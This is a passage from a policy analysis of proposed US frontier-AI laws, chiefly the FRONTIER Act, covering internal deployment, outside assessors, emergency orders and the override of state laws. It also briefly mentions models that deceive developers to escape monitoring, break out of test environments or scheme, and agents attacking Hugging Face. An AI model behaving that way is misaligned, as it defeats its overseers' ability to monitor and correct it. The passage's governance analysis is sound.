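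Early disclosure could also leak secrets. A list of data sources helps competitors, as xAI argues in its case against California's AB 2013, and a description of weak monitoring helps thieves. Confidential reports reduce this danger, but the public can't check them.

The third objection is that tests of unfinished models are unreliable, so a good result in April could be falsely reassuring. Some of the necessary tests don't exist even for finished models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, warns that the plan depends on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that don't exist yet, and predicts that creating them will take years.

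These objections are strongest against a rule that requires approval before training. They are much weaker against rules that require a developer to record why it chose its data, monitor its agents or report an escape, because none of these depends on a good test of a half-trained model. The difficulty of testing unfinished models also doesn't justify waiting until release to test a model that is already deployed internally. The example model finishes training on 30 June, so most of the tests its developer could run in September would work just as well on 1 July.

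### Regulating the company instead of each model

Regulators could also examine the company as a whole, including its security, monitoring and decision-making, regardless of which models it was running. Nobody would then have to decide when an internal pilot became "extensive" or whether a fine-tuned copy was a new model. If the rules covered companies according to their spending, a developer couldn't escape them by training a capable model with less computing power.

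In 2025, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* suggested combining the two approaches, with thresholds for a model's computing use and test results as well as for a company's revenue and research spending. Its main safety duties still applied "prior to deployment". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the FRONTIER Act partly because it would have each of the largest developers' frameworks assessed instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. He expects this to keep the rules flexible as models and safety practices change.

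One objection is that a company with good procedures can still build a dangerous model. A review of the whole company could also come too late to catch a problem with one model. If reports came out on 1 June and 1 December, the example model's 76 days of internal use would fall between them. Spending thresholds may also miss a small company that makes a dangerous model at low cost by distilling a much larger one.

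Company-level rules therefore work best alongside duties that apply when something happens to a particular model. The FRONTIER Act takes this mixed approach.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026 as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. Trahan proposed revisions in November, so later versions may differ from the July text.

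The July bill uses the same threshold as the state laws, 10^26 operations, and divides developers into tiers by their finances over the previous three years:

| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Transparency reports at release, incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also registration, a published framework, an annual audit and summaries of internal risk |
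| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current registration. This is step 3 on the four-step scale, and unlike New York's rule, it would apply nationwide. But the registration requires much the same details as New York's statement and doesn't mention any particular training run, so the Commerce Department would learn less from it than the European Commission learns from its two-week notice. The fine for operating without a registration is $10,000 a day, or $920,000 over the example model's pretraining.

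The bill does more about internal deployment. A large developer's framework would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, without the state laws' vague qualifier "extensively". Every three months, the developer would have to send Commerce a summary of "an assessment" of the risks from internal use. California's SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment", which might let a developer that has done no assessment send nothing. A Commerce official would have to review these reports, while California's emergency office does not have to review the ones it receives.

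The FRONTIER Act also defines an incident more broadly than the state laws do. The state laws require a developer to report a loss of control or a theft of weights only if somebody is killed or injured. The bill would require a report within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to believe that either has happened, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control, though the bill doesn't define that phrase. The bill also covers models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring. The sponsors' earlier draft left this out, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

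The bill would fix part of a problem with how state laws treat updates. It lists new features and published weights as examples of a substantial modification, and Commerce would write the detailed criteria. A developer could no longer rely on its own test that ignored new tools. However, the definition concerns changes in how a model is "deployed", which in this bill means giving it to outsiders, so changes to an internal model would not count.

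A company that never sells anything could escape most of these duties, because both higher tiers require revenue. Suppose a laboratory raised $5 billion from investors, spent it on a frontier model and used the model only for its own research. Without $50 million in revenue, it would remain in the lowest tier and face no requirements for registration, a framework or internal summaries, though it would still have to report incidents. Dropping the revenue test would fix this weakness. The state laws share it, but it is odd in a bill that puts so much emphasis on covering internal use.

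Commerce could also raise the thresholds for computing power and money but not lower them. If companies learned to build equally dangerous models with half the computing power, officials would need a new law to cover those models.

### Outside assessors

Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, which the Commerce Department would license and could inspect. Its assessors would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. Their work would have to cover risks from internal use as well as from release.

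Illinois's auditors will check only whether a company followed its own rules, while the federal assessors would judge whether those rules are good enough. The FRONTIER Act would require a compliance audit of large developers similar to Illinois's, so the biggest companies would have both kinds of review.

The standard that assessors would apply is a weak point of the bill. Risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the bill has no method for weighing the two. A developer that expected its model to cure several diseases could argue that a considerable risk of disaster was acceptable. The people who would bear that risk might not be the ones who benefit.

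The assessors also could not stop anything themselves. They would recommend corrections, the developer would reply within 14 days, and the assessors would then give an opinion on the reply. Under the bill, later regulations would specify when a correction becomes mandatory. If assessors found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce.

### Emergency orders

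The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. No federal or state law discussed so far gives officials such an explicit power over internal use. The power would apply to frontier developers of every size, including the laboratory with no revenue.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Normally the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the order could take effect at once if the danger left no time for that. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which Commerce would have to justify the order. Until there was a final order, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding that the risk still existed.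 Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

If Commerce had this power in 2027 and served a provisional order on the example developer on 1 July, staff would have to stop using the model that day. The order would expire by 15 August. If Commerce replaced it on that date with a 90-day final order, the model would be unavailable until 13 November, nearly two months after its planned release.

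An order could also cover models the developer later trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, which would make it harder to evade the order through distillation. The Secretary's power to stop pretraining is less certain. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and the example model doesn't pass that figure until about 20 June. A court might accept that "development" includes earlier training, but Congress could avoid the dispute by adding models still in training to the definition.

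These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to repeat what happened in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. The department could still do so by saying it was worried about foreign access rather than an imminent catastrophe.

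The government can use this power effectively only if it has good information. In July 2026, Commerce could hardly have suspended the agents that were attacking Hugging Face, because even OpenAI didn't know what they were doing. The known damage was also far below the bill's threshold for catastrophic risk, which uses the same figures as the state laws.

### The other bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have officials evaluate models for scheming and loss of control, two of the main dangers of internal use. But Kwon and Casper find that officials could enforce the bill only when a developer releases a model to outsiders, even if the model had already been dangerous inside the company. Officials could demand code, data and weights, but they would first need to know which company to ask.

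According to Hashim and colleagues, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. That is a heavier duty than the FRONTIER Act's transparency report, but it applies at the stage current rules already cover best. An approval rule for release would also let a company keep using a rejected model internally, unless the law separately covered that use.

The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. The outline, published by Jacobs's office as *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), includes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". Maloy talks about companies showing that they have done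 the necessary work before systems "go into wide use". Jacobs's concern suggests duties before release, but a rule that applies at release could address Maloy's. The bill's wording will have to settle when the duties begin.

| Proposal | Where its strongest power applies | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Release | Bill, introduced September 2025, not passed |
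| Great American AI Act | Set mainly through company frameworks and audits | Discussion draft from June; parts became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Development, internal use and release | Bill, sent to House committees in July, not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Release | Senate bill, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Not yet settled | Outline, published 19 November |

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

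### Would any bill cover data selection?

The FRONTIER Act sets no requirements for what goes into training data. An assessor could still ask why a very large developer had kept papers on dangerous viruses and recommend filtering them out next time. The bill also lets Commerce set minimum requirements for frameworks, so Commerce might be able to require every framework to explain the company's approach to filtering. But the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Lori Trahan's office, calls Commerce's rule-making authority "narrow", and a developer could challenge a rule that the bill doesn't clearly mention.

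The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let officials ask for data, which could reveal what a developer had left in it. That power would be useful for an investigation, but it doesn't specify what developers should remove. The announcement of the SAFE AI Act doesn't mention training data.

Federal law could even reduce what the public learns. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from regulating AI model development. Trahan's office confirmed that the ban would override AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

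The FRONTIER Act is narrower, overriding state rules on disclosing information about a model's training only where the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. Most of AB 2013 would probably survive, since it covers matters such as copyright, personal information and data sources. The most doubtful part is the requirement to say whether and why a developer cleaned its data, which is also the clause that comes closest to covering safety filtering. If the example developer had removed the virology papers to prevent a catastrophe, it could argue that federal law exempted it from disclosing this under AB 2013.

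A state might still be able to order developers to filter dangerous material out of their training data. The bill overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and a direct limit on training data doesn't fall into any of these categories. No state has such a law, so this argument is untested.

### Who supports these bills?

Some people who often disagree about regulation support the FRONTIER Act. King calls it the most promising proposal so far. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Capitol Releases, says it has flaws but is "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Fathom, which promotes independent checks on AI, welcomed the bill's licensed assessors.

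Safety groups are more divided. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, prefers the bill to the June draft but objects that it overrides state laws and lacks a whistleblower channel. The June draft would have protected employees from retaliation, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. Leaving out that protection is a serious mistake in a bill about internal use, where employees are often the only witnesses. The bill does let members of the public report incidents to Commerce confidentially, but it would not protect an engineer who did so if the company found out.

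OpenAI has proposed that Congress adopt the main state rules as a national standard and then override the state laws. Anthropic has asked for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Both positions are broadly consistent with the FRONTIER Act, but neither is an endorsement of it. The bill doesn't require the safety documentation that OpenAI called for in September as a condition of continuing frontier reinforcement learning runs.

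In his June order, President Trump refused to create mandatory licensing, so White House support for a bill like the MONITOR Act is uncertain, even though administration officials stopped two models that month. Officials have also sought a federal law that overrides state ones, the Washington Examiner reports. Overriding state laws divides Republicans, and Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter". The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger protections, the opposite of the FRONTIER Act's approach.

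*Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), published on 1 December, argues that voters backed limits on AI in the midterm elections and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them.

### The example model under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose Congress passed the July text this session, the president signed it on 1 January 2027, and the example developer had spent $2 billion on AI over the previous three years. The developer would count as a large developer but not a very large one, so it would never need the licensed assessors.

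Many of the bill's duties start a year after it becomes law, which makes a great difference to the example model:

| Stage in 2027 | If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 | The same stage once all duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Data fixed, 1 February | Nothing | Nothing specific to data |
| Pretraining, from 1 March | No registration yet | Registration and a published framework |
| Internal use, from 1 July | Incident reports and three-monthly summaries, if Commerce has set up its reporting channels by the 30 June deadline | The same, plus the review promised in the framework |
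| Release, 15 September | Transparency report | Transparency report |
| New tools, 1 December | Another report, if the change is substantial | The same |

The bill does not delay its override of state laws. From 1 January 2027, California might be unable to enforce SB 53's requirement to publish and follow a framework, while the federal version would not be due until 1 January 2028. The example developer could finalize its data, train the model, use it for 76 days, release it and add new tools, all without an enforceable American requirement to follow a framework. The EU's rules would still apply.

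The Institute for Security and Technology warned about this kind of gap in June, when it criticised plans to override state laws before their replacements were ready. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws they are targeting, although the bill's limit to "new" state obligations might spare laws already in force. Congress could close the gap by letting the state laws stand until the federal duties begin.
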